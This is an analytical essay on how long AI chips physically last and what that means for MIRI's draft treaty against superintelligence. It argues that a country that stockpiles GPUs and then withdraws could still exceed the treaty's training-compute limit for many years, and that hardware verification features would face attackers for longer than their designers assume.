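The draft treaty against superintelligence written by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies partly on AI chips having short lives. It presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of chip-making equipment. According to the treaty's commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It, chip sales affect a country's AI capacity only briefly because the life cycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years". But a fab can keep producing chips long after its owner has withdrawn from the treaty.

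MIRI expects the stock of useful AI hardware in countries that never join to shrink gradually, because chips break down with use and become obsolete with age. MIRI doesn't give a rate.

The assumption is roughly right about commercial life, since frontier developers have moved on from each recent chip design after two to four and a half years, but it is probably wrong about how long the chips physically last. A country that bought 100,000 GPUs and then left the treaty could expect most of them to be running four years later, and perhaps for much longer.

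The two meanings come apart under a treaty, because the treaty would halt the race that makes old chips obsolete. What matters then is whether the chips can still train a forbidden model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If training software achieves 35% of that, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in

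10^24 / (100,000 × 0.35 × 10^15) = 28,600 seconds

or about eight hours. Fewer than 400 H100s could do it in 90 days. Wear would have to destroy more than 99.6% of the cluster before the ban became physically impossible to break on that timescale. Even at 3% a year with no swapping, this would take 23 years.

Old chips could also become more dangerous. The draft notes that better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computing power. If research continued outside the treaty, a cluster that had lost a fifth of its GPUs could still train a better model than it could when new. MIRI recognises the risk and thinks a country with few chips would need many years to exploit it. A former member that had stockpiled chips before leaving would need less time.

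The distinction between chips and fabs still holds, since a fab can replace worn-out chips indefinitely. But the commentary overstates the case for treating chip sales as low-risk. Other parts of the draft would have to protect against a member that buys chips and then leaves. Members must keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility, and a country that withdraws must help to neutralise its large clusters over the following 12 months. If it refused, the other members would have to seize or disable the chips, because waiting for them to wear out would take far too long.

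*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes security features built into chips and argues that a chip life of about three years limits the time attackers have to find a way around them. If chips last seven years or more, an attacker holding one has at least twice as long, and can apply what they learn to every chip of that design still running. Designers of such features would do better to plan for the longer period.
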